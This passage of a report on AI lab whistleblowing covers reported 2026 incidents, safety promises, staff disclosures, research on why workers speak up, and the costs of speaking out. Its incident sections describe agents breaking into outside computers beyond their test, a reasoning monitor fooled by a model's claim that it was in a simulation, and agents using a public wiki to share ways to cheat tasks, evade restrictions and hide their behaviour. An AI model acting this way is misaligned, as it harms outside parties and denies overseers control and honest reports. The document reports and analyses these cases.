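Anthropic first blamed this mainly on faulty equipment and procedures. It reasoned that Claude, having been told it was in a simulation, mistook real systems for part of it. On 9 September Anthropic revised this explanation and admitted that it had drawn too strong a conclusion from what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 attack from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed the model to continue. Even the research model's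 decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

The same review gives some support to staff who distrust a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads this reasoning after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because it, too, accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The company's live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

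Anthropic's September post also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its July search had missed. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its practice target and tried eight times to quit. With no way to quit, it looked for another solution and broke into an outsider's machine, where it viewed one person's private information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

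METR has since agreed to investigate all four for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators, so staff who know more about these tests can tell someone outside the company.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Because they wanted an open environment, the institute needed, rather than a sealed one, better limits on what the model could do online.

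Anthropic has acknowledged, against its own interest, that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran. It did not describe these omissions as breaches of a law or of its safety framework. The break-ins are legally different, because unauthorised access to a company's computers is usually a crime when a person does it. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to open an investigation if a victim filed a criminal complaint. A worker who reported the open connection before any attack could have pointed only to a danger.

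### Protection of weights and secrets

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Research secrets, such as a cheaper way to train, can be nearly as valuable to a rival as the weights.

The best-known complaint is a 2023 internal memo on security by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had argued in the memo that OpenAI's defences were nowhere near good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights and key technical secrets. He first shared the memo with colleagues and a few leaders, then with some board members after a serious security incident.

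The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems that held the models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no tie to a foreign government. OpenAI told the Times that it appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but disagreed with his description of its security. It also said that it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined.

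The evidence comes from a named witness, and the company accepts that he raised the matter but not that he was right. The memo's contents are known mostly from his own account. The only duty at stake then was a business's ordinary duty to look after its property. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, so an employee who wrote a similar memo today could point to a broken commitment if the company's practice fell short of what it had published.

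In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited how many employees could see sensitive projects and had begun to block internet connections by default. A year later its agents got out through an internet-connected shared server, and an outside security firm separately found a way into the company's systems. These episodes do not show that anyone stole weights, but they suggest that Aschenbrenner's general doubt about OpenAI's defences still applied after the particular weaknesses he wrote about were gone.

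### Safety tests and launch dates

Complaints that a company hurried its tests are common, but good evidence for them is scarce. The clearest case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that summer that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush a new procedure, meant to catch catastrophic risks, to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already set. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. A member of the team responsible for the procedure, also anonymous, said that the tests took a single week, which was tight but enough time to complete them, and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

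In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to assess a new model, whereas GPT-4's testers had months. OpenAI replied that it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating tests. This addresses some of the concern, since a company can run thousands of automated tests at once.

This argument is less persuasive for agents. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Reading such a record takes time, and repeating the test and finding out why the model acted as it did takes longer. But more time alone would not have been enough. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated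 with signs that it was real.

In 2026, OpenAI executives told two employees that testing had to keep pace with a release, but the employees' complaint was about monitoring, not the length of the tests. The public evidence about tests that were cut short therefore consists of anonymous testimony and a partial admission from inside the team. The people who spoke about GPT-4o could point to a voluntary commitment OpenAI had given the White House in 2023 to test its models before release. The commitment set no minimum testing time, so a hurried test did not clearly break it.

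### Promises about safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned the following May and said the team had been "struggling for compute". Leike had disagreed with the leadership for some time about the company's priorities, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The same week OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

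Leike is a strong witness because he was senior, spoke under his own name and led the team that was supposed to receive the computing power. He complained of a shortage but published no figures showing how much of the 20% arrived. The promise was a public announcement, not part of a safety framework, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety work. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), left in October 2024, and the company dissolved his team. His colleague Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, citing his departure and the end of the team among her reasons, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Leike joined Anthropic and became co-lead of alignment research.

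In September 2026, Sam Altman promised to let in outside evaluators. Within weeks, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. Balesni, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations.

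This is a warning about what a company might do, from named people who had worked close to the matter. It does not establish that OpenAI broke its promise. Neither Leike nor the three researchers identified a clause of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had broken. If the three researchers had done so, their legal position would have been much stronger, because SB 53 holds companies to the frameworks they publish.

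### Incidents kept quiet

The best-documented example is the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring of 2026. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, and NDTV reprinted its article as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a programmers' site that anyone can edit. From May, the agents used it to share ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behaviour. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

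Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that some of the company's investigators wanted to look more widely at what its agents had been doing, but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation, and said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack.

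That last point is true but does not explain the weeks of silence. OpenAI confirmed the takeover of wiki sites the next day and, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, said its practices for disclosing such behaviour "need to expand". It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting it. The incident is therefore confirmed, but the account of internal resistance comes from anonymous sources and has been flatly denied.

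Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI described six cases in which models had covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet, and said it would investigate and report such behaviour from then on. Nine days later it revealed that agents had used several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, in ways it had not anticipated, though it did not consider these breaches. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that on the same day OpenAI confirmed 53 cases in which images uploaded by ChatGPT users ended up on image-hosting sites. Those users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but few of them probably expected their images to end up there.

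Google was more open with the companies affected. In May its model Gemini broke into three companies during tests run by Irregular, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it had found online. As before, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the test environment had an open internet connection. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Irregular told Google in late July, and Google informed the three businesses and the federal authorities. It chose not to tell the public, reasoning that Gemini had done no damage, and confirmed the break-ins only when The Wall Street Journal asked. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few leading labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. No employee is on record as objecting.

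OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 because, in their view, he had not been candid with them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman returned within days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. A later investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". However, Transformer cites a report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Toner spoke on the record and had direct knowledge, but she had recently been on the losing side of a dispute with Altman.

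Keeping an incident secret is more likely to break the law than any of the other practices, because laws on data breaches and AI safety can require a company to tell the authorities or the victims. Whether a company has to report an incident usually depends on what happened. It may have no duty to report that agents filled a wiki with notes, but several laws may apply if agents opened someone's private files.

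### The six practices compared

The strongest evidence comes from companies' own admissions, which mostly concern accidents that had already happened. Warnings about what might happen next depend far more on the testimony of the people who gave them.

| Practice | Main case | Who raised it | Company's answer | Strength of evidence | Broken rule or danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on models that staff doubt they can control | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | More than two dozen anonymous sources; Coxon and others by name | Both companies may slow releases; Anthropic agrees that internal use is not safe in itself | Many witnesses, few details; METR documents similar behaviour in earlier models | Danger |
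| Test environments with a route to the internet | Four Claude incidents, January to July 2026 | Anthropic itself | Admitted the faults, revised its explanation and brought in METR | Very strong: company admission | Danger until the break-ins, which may be unlawful |
| Weak security for weights and secrets | OpenAI, 2023 | Aschenbrenner, in a memo | Rejected his description of its security | Moderate: named witness, contents known mainly from his account | Danger then; possibly a broken commitment under SB 53 now |
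| Safety tests cut short for a launch | GPT-4o, 2024 | Anonymous staff | Denied cutting corners, admitted a stressful launch | Moderate: anonymous, with a partial admission from the testing team | Danger; the voluntary promise set no minimum time |
| Departing from a safety framework or promise | OpenAI's 20% computing pledge, 2023–24 | Leike | Closed the team and spread its work across research | Moderate: senior named witness, no published figures | Public promise, not a legal duty |
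| Withholding incidents | German wiki, 2026 | Outside researchers and anonymous insiders | Confirmed the incident, denied that lawyers obstructed inquiry | Strong on the incident, weaker on the obstruction | Depends on the harm and who was owed notice |

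## When does a private worry become a disclosure?

Many people at AI labs worry about how their employers handle powerful models, but few have reported anything. The same is true of workers in hospitals, banks and government offices. Researchers have spent about forty years studying why some workers who see something wrong speak up and others don't.

### What studies of other workplaces have found

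Most of this research starts from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), in which the American management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli described whistleblowing as a chain of decisions. The worker decides whether the practice is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, and how to treat the worker. Workers have to guess how the organisation will respond before they decide, so those who expect to change nothing, or to suffer for reporting, have reason to keep quiet however wrong the practice is.

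*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, tested many of the suggested causes of whistleblowing together by statistically pooling 193 correlations from 26 samples and 18,781 people. Compared with people who saw wrongdoing and did nothing, whistleblowers tended to be better educated and more senior, to do their jobs well and to score higher on tests of moral reasoning. Some of the earlier studies had asked people whether they would report an imagined case, and others whether they had reported a real one. The main finding was that personal traits, working conditions and the nature of the wrongdoing all predicted what people said they would do better than what they had done. So a factor that strongly affects people's stated intentions, such as the threat of reprisal, may be a much weaker predictor of their actions.

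In a Dutch experiment, students were far less likely to report an unethical study than other students predicted they themselves would be. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting others for a study of sensory deprivation, after telling them that earlier participants had panicked. The students could write the statement, refuse, or report the study to an ethics committee by posting a form. 76.5% wrote the statement, 14.1% refused and 9.4% reported the study. When 138 other students were told about the situation and asked what they would do, 64.5% said they would report it and 3.6% said they would comply. The students in the experiment faced a stranger for half an hour, with no career at stake, so the exact figures don't carry over to a workplace. But the results are a good reason to doubt confident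 predictions that lab staff would speak up if something were really wrong.

Workers are more likely to report harm that they consider serious. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, federal employees rated saving lives as a more important reason to report than any reward or punishment for themselves. The results, published in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), also showed that respondents cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about how it would treat them. The survey measured stated motives, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit fear. But *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) had found something similar in private companies. Of the 40 employees interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. The most common reason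 was fear of a bad label, such as troublemaker, and another was that raising the issue would be pointless.

The quality of the evidence also matters, because a worker who has only a suspicion cannot be sure there is anything to report. *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (Near, Rehg, Van Scotter and Miceli, 2004) surveyed staff at a large US military base and found that those who had seen mismanagement or sexual harassment were more likely to report it than those who had seen safety problems, theft or waste. Uncertainty may be one reason safety problems were reported less often, and another may be that they often have no particular victim. *Prediction of Whistleblowing or Non-reporting Observation* (Cassematis and Wortley, 2013) compared Australian public servants who had reported wrongdoing with others who had seen it and stayed silent. The two groups differed little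 in age, sex, length of service or job satisfaction. They differed more in other ways, including how serious they thought the wrongdoing was, how much they feared reprisals, and whether they felt they were its victims.

Support from a supervisor or colleagues makes reporting less lonely, but when many people know about a problem, each may wait for someone else to report it. The classic evidence for this second effect comes from outside the workplace. In a 1968 study by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students overheard what seemed to be a person having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

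More recent work has added to the list of factors without settling how much each one matters. Nicholls, Fairs, Toner and colleagues (2021), in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, reviewed 217 studies and sorted the influences on whistleblowing intentions into eight groups, including costs and benefits, expected outcomes, the nature of the offence, and social factors. Most of this literature is still limited to what people say they would do. Studies of real reports are also limited, because researchers usually question people after the event, and someone who has suffered for reporting has every reason to remember the harm as grave and the evidence as clear.

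The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards to people whose information leads to a successful case. About three-quarters of the insiders who won awards had first raised the matter inside the company, or understood that their superiors already knew. Award winners are unusual because their information was good enough to win a case and they could earn money by going to the regulator, but most still raised it internally first.

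### The choice as an inequality

These findings fit a simple rule. A worker will disclose something if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the disclosure changes something, H is the harm that the change would avert, and C is the personal cost. H means the harm as the worker counts it, so it is smaller for someone who cares less about strangers. C includes lost pay, legal bills, damaged friendships and the label of troublemaker. Most of the factors in the research belong to one of the three terms. Seriousness and good evidence raise H, a record of managers acting on complaints raises p, and fear of reprisal raises C.

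The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works. A real worker would not put everything in dollars so neatly. The imagined worker has noticed that nobody monitors a class of model tests, and thinks fixing this would avert $10 million of harm.

| Option | p | H | p × H | C | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email an executive | 2% | $10m | $200,000 | $20,000 | +$180,000 |
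| Leak to a reporter | 5% | $10m | $500,000 | $400,000 | +$100,000 |
| Leak, after a reply that halves the worker's estimate of the harm | 5% | $5m | $250,000 | $400,000 | −$150,000 |
| Leak, if the story would probably sink without trace | 2% | $10m | $200,000 | $400,000 | −$200,000 |

Emailing an executive and leaking are both better than silence, but the email is the better of the two, so the worker sends it. If the executive brushes it aside, a second email has almost no chance of working, and leaking becomes the best option left. The worker has gone from loyal employee to anonymous source without any change in values. The SEC's award winners usually raised their concerns internally before going outside, too. The same may have happened with the emails about monitoring that OpenAI executives answered with a release date, though nobody outside the newspaper knows who showed it the emails.

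In the third row, the executive has answered with reasons and the worker now thinks the harm is half as large, so leaking is no longer worthwhile. A company can therefore reduce leaks by answering complaints well, which is much cheaper than catching leakers. A reassuring but false answer works just as well until the worker finds out it is false.

Workers probably go wrong most often in estimating p, because a disclosure works only if somebody believes it, has the power to act, and acts in time. On 27 June OpenAI's security staff knew that agents were using a server as a message board, and they let the test run for another week. An employee who had warned of the same thing would have been believed but might still have changed nothing.

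Financial rewards can make employees more willing to report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 41% of the cases in health care, where a worker who reports fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers. In other industries they exposed about 14%. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in other ways too. No comparable reward exists for reporting that a lab failed to monitor its models, unless the failure also broke a rule already covered by a reward program.

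The rule has an obvious difficulty when the harm is human extinction. If a worker puts even a modest chance on AI killing everyone, H is so large that p × H should exceed almost any personal cost, and everyone who believes this ought to be speaking out. Many say they believe it and most have not resigned. A sceptic may conclude that they don't mean it. Another explanation is that they think they can do more good by staying and working on safety. Write q for the chance that staying silently in the job averts the harm. The rule becomes

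(p − q) × H > C

and if q is larger than p, no increase in H will ever satisfy it. With p at 5% and q at 3% the earlier leak loses, since 2% of $10 million is $200,000 and the cost is $400,000. With q at 6% the left side is negative, and a greater danger only makes it more so. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about where they have more influence. Higher stakes harden both camps.

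### Why Jacob Coxon left

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best-documented recent case, mostly because he gave many interviews. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety.

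His reasons partly match the research. He feared the most serious kind of harm, and he described people as gambling "with our lives", which included his own. That gave him something of the sense of being a victim that Cassematis and Wortley found to be important. Mint, drawing on a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he also took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic first and considered moving to a safety role there. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". In terms of the rule, he had come to believe that q was close to zero, and possibly negative.

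He had no evidence of a particular wrong. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that pressure to race might later lead a company to "skip steps in the oversight process". He also described things he had seen at work, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, which he called a daily fact of the job. But the case against the companies was a forecast, so a worker who only wanted to report a breach would have had no breach to report.

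Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, since according to Axios the company's staff must stay for six months before they own any. But he kept the equity he had earned at OpenAI. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had been in their jobs for years and presumably left with their stock. Coxon cited his loss as evidence of his credibility, saying that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

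Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he accepted in his thread that one resignation would not slow the race, and saw his as adding an insider's voice to others. The thread had over 115 million views by the next day, and within a week the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had all called for slower development. The response surprised him, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprint of the Journal's profile. Near and Miceli's chain assumes that a worker has some idea whether reporting will work. This researcher was fairly junior and had almost no public profile, so his complaint ought to have counted for less, but it got a larger reaction than any of the senior people who had left before him.

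He probably didn't do a calculation. He told the New York Times, in an article that The Irish Times reprinted, that it was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". He said the Hugging Face attack had added to his fears. The rule describes the pressures on a person better than it describes their thinking, and those pressures can build for months before anything visible happens.

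Some supporters of faster AI development believe Coxon's exit was part of a coordinated plot, helped by groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and has funded much AI safety work. Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and only afterwards sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Mint reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him before he left that he was right to go. Coxon's account and Mint's are compatible if he had already decided and wanted reassurance. Activists certainly helped spread what he wrote, but that is not evidence of why he wrote it.

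### The colleagues who followed

Coxon's message was already familiar inside the labs. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, in a message the Times quoted. A dozen employees at several companies told the newspaper that staff were discussing his posts in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of them said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development.

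Others then said under their own names what they had been saying in private. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. CNN reported this as under 10%, but the post has "greater than", as quoted directly in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He soon added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present models had little chance of gaining such power. Julie Steele of OpenAI wrote that the companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would "kill us all".

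None of them resigned with Coxon, and they had found a way to speak without giving up as much as he did. Connor Leahy, who runs the US arm of the campaign group ControlAI, told the Times that researchers had long kept quiet because they feared sounding too alarmist or extreme, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Their fear is similar to the fear of a bad label that Milliken and colleagues' interviewees described. After 115 million views and an endorsement from a senior colleague, saying the same thing no longer makes anyone stand out. Each person who speaks lowers the risk for the next, so a workforce can be silent for years and then talk all at once, without many people having changed their minds.

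### Speaking in numbers

Six weeks earlier, Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had taken a smaller step together by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of 28 July. A copy of the signatures saved that day had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total was 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and later reached nearly 1,400.

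A group letter makes speaking safer, because a company can't easily punish a thousand people. One more name may raise the chance of success by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but that may be reason enough to sign if signing has no downside. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, described another benefit in a comment on his signature. He signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, as Gold (2026) also reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. It removes one cause of the bystander's delay, since nobody needs to wonder whether the others have noticed anything.

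The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. It requested only the tools to slow AI down, though Gold's report describes it as urging the government to do so. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which supports the letter, credits this wording with much of the letter's success, because people could sign whether or not they thought the time had come to use those tools. One Anthropic signer, Jeremy Hadfield, wrote that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

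Signing did not require much defiance either. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. By contrast, the 2024 "right to warn" letter criticised the companies' own confidentiality agreements, and six of its 13 signatories stayed anonymous, The Hill reported at the time. Yet about a quarter of those who signed the July 2026 letter, 267 of 1,134, still withheld their names, even though a chief executive had signed it. Some of them may dislike publicity, but it would be odd if fear had nothing to do with it.

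The list is therefore weak evidence that a thousand employees would oppose their employers. It's better evidence of how many were worried about the industry's direction, though the share depends on whom one counts. thezvi quotes a rough tally by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its headcount on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang later guessed 8 to 10%. LinkedIn's totals include salespeople and recruiters, some of whom signed, and the Google figure is particularly doubtful because employees outside DeepMind also signed.

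A newer group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, is trying to influence the companies themselves. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's posts. According to The Irish Times, it began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers jointly hold a company to its safety commitments. Mishkin wrote that people at AI companies might be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition is trying to raise q, the influence of people who keep their jobs. If it worked, it would give staff a reason to stay without requiring their silence. Its task is harder than the July letter's, because a chief executive who is happy to ask governments for help may not welcome organised staff asking why a promised test did not happen.

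### Facts and judgements

Coxon rejects the word whistleblower. He told the Journal that he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what researchers discuss in private. Most of the people who spoke out with him also revealed no secrets. Hubinger's 10% is an estimate, and the 70 comments left by signers of the July letter are almost all opinions about the race, the need for coordination, or China. Hadfield's comment is the closest to an observation. He wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety, but he did not name a lab or give a specific example.

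The one factual claim in Coxon's thread was that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Nobody can check this without knowing who they were, though Hubinger's reply gives it some support.

Other insiders have disclosed facts. The two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring particular tests. The people who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki said that OpenAI officials had known of the takeover for weeks. Others could check both claims and act on them, by switching on the monitoring or telling the public about the wiki. Disclosing a fact is also riskier than sharing an opinion. A fact that only a dozen people know can be traced to that group, while a thousand people may hold the same opinion, and a confidentiality agreement does not cover a worker's fears.

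The companies' responses have differed accordingly. Anthropic's chief executive said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. OpenAI had dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. When New York City councillors asked about this on 5 October, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know whether that was why they were dismissed, and that the company had strong policies against retaliation for reporting safety concerns.

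As a result, the public hears more of insiders' judgements than of the facts behind them. Insiders run the least risk when they say that AI may kill everyone and some of the greatest when they say that a particular server had no monitoring last month, though the second statement would be far more useful to an engineer or a regulator. Judgements can still persuade a legislature or a chief executive to ask for the facts. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that New York's council speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify on the city's bills, and she invited Coxon, who had no secrets to offer.

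### Which conditions recur

Nearly everyone in the record complained internally first, including the OpenAI emailers, Coxon, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike. None of those named came away satisfied. This fits the SEC's figures, and it means the manager's reply is probably the most important thing a company controls.

Employees often take their concerns further after an incident. Aschenbrenner took his security memo to OpenAI board members after a serious incident. The July letter came a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, though staff may have started to circulate it earlier. Coxon cited the same attack. An accident strengthens employees' evidence because they can point to something that has happened instead of a forecast. If the accident is public, they can also cite it without revealing anything themselves.

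Support from colleagues also recurs, in the group chats, the letters and Coxon's meeting with Kokotajlo. Strong evidence of a specific wrong is not a common feature, and neither is confidence that speaking out will work. Coxon, for one, expected little. Evidence may matter more in other industries because people there usually report a past act that somebody can prove. Staff who believe that an enormous danger is still to come seem willing to speak out without proof, as long as they talk about the danger and not about an offence.

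These patterns come from the few people reporters chose to write about. The record leaves out staff who worried but never told anyone, so nobody knows whether they had weaker evidence, worse managers, more financial pressure or more trust in their employers. The 96% who did not sign the July letter can't be used to study them, because that group mixes people who were afraid to sign with people who were unconcerned, were busy or thought the letter was a bad idea. The record also omits complaints that worked. If an engineer told a manager that a test had no monitoring and the manager fixed it that afternoon, there was no story, so a count of published cases will make managers look less responsive than they are.

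The usual remedy is to survey everyone who saw a problem, as surveys of American and Australian public servants have done. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has begun such a survey with Coventry University. It is open to any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and asks what concerns people could raise, what stops them, and which channels they would use. AIWI has promised a report. The fears AIWI is trying to measure could also keep people from answering. Every question is optional, and respondents need not name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes some trivial questions that only a lab employee could answer and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the form. It promises not to collect metadata, meaning data about how and when someone responds, but also says that it monitors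 metadata on completion. A nervous employee who notices this contradiction may not finish the survey.

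## What does speaking out cost?

Workers deciding whether to disclose something have to guess what they could lose, and an AI lab controls much of that. It drafts their contracts, decides when they can sell their shares, and can fire them the same day they speak out. It has ordinary business reasons for most of these powers, but they also deter critics.

### How a company can silence staff

When they join, nearly all lab employees sign a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to share information the company has not made public. If they breach it, the company has grounds to dismiss them and sue for damages. Labs have good reason to want this, since a rival who learned how they train their models could save a great deal of time and computing power. But an agreement this broad also forbids employees to reveal, for example, that nobody monitored a particular test last month.

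A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, including true criticism based only on public facts. Companies usually ask employees to sign one when they leave, in exchange for money. Someone who has signed one may be unable to explain why they resigned.

Shares give these contracts much of their force. A large part of lab employees' pay is in shares that vest, meaning that the worker comes to own them gradually. Someone with $4 million in shares vesting evenly over four years who loses the job after 18 months forfeits $2.5 million. Losing unvested shares this way is normal in the technology industry and needs no special clause. Some contracts also let a company cancel vested shares. Staff at a privately owned company can generally sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a former employee may worry about being left out of the next one.

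Most American private-sector jobs are "at will", which means the employer can dismiss a worker without notice, for any legal reason or none. Dismissal also cuts the worker off from emails and records that might support a complaint. Foreign staff may also have to leave the country, because holders of the common H-1B visa usually have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

A company can sue a worker for damages over trade secrets even after the job ends, and a worker who would eventually win still has to pay lawyers in the meantime. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking secrets for a job at OpenAI, but that dispute was about competition. No lab is publicly known to have sued an employee over a safety warning, so the size of this risk is a guess.

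The damage to a worker's reputation is also hard to estimate. Few companies train the most capable models, and their researchers tend to know one another. Some prominent critics have still done well. Jan Leike left OpenAI for a senior post at Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. But their reputations helped them, and a little-known engineer with a dismissal for mishandling information on record would probably have a harder time.

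### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer reported that he wrote he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his shares at nearly $2 million. The New York Times reported about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

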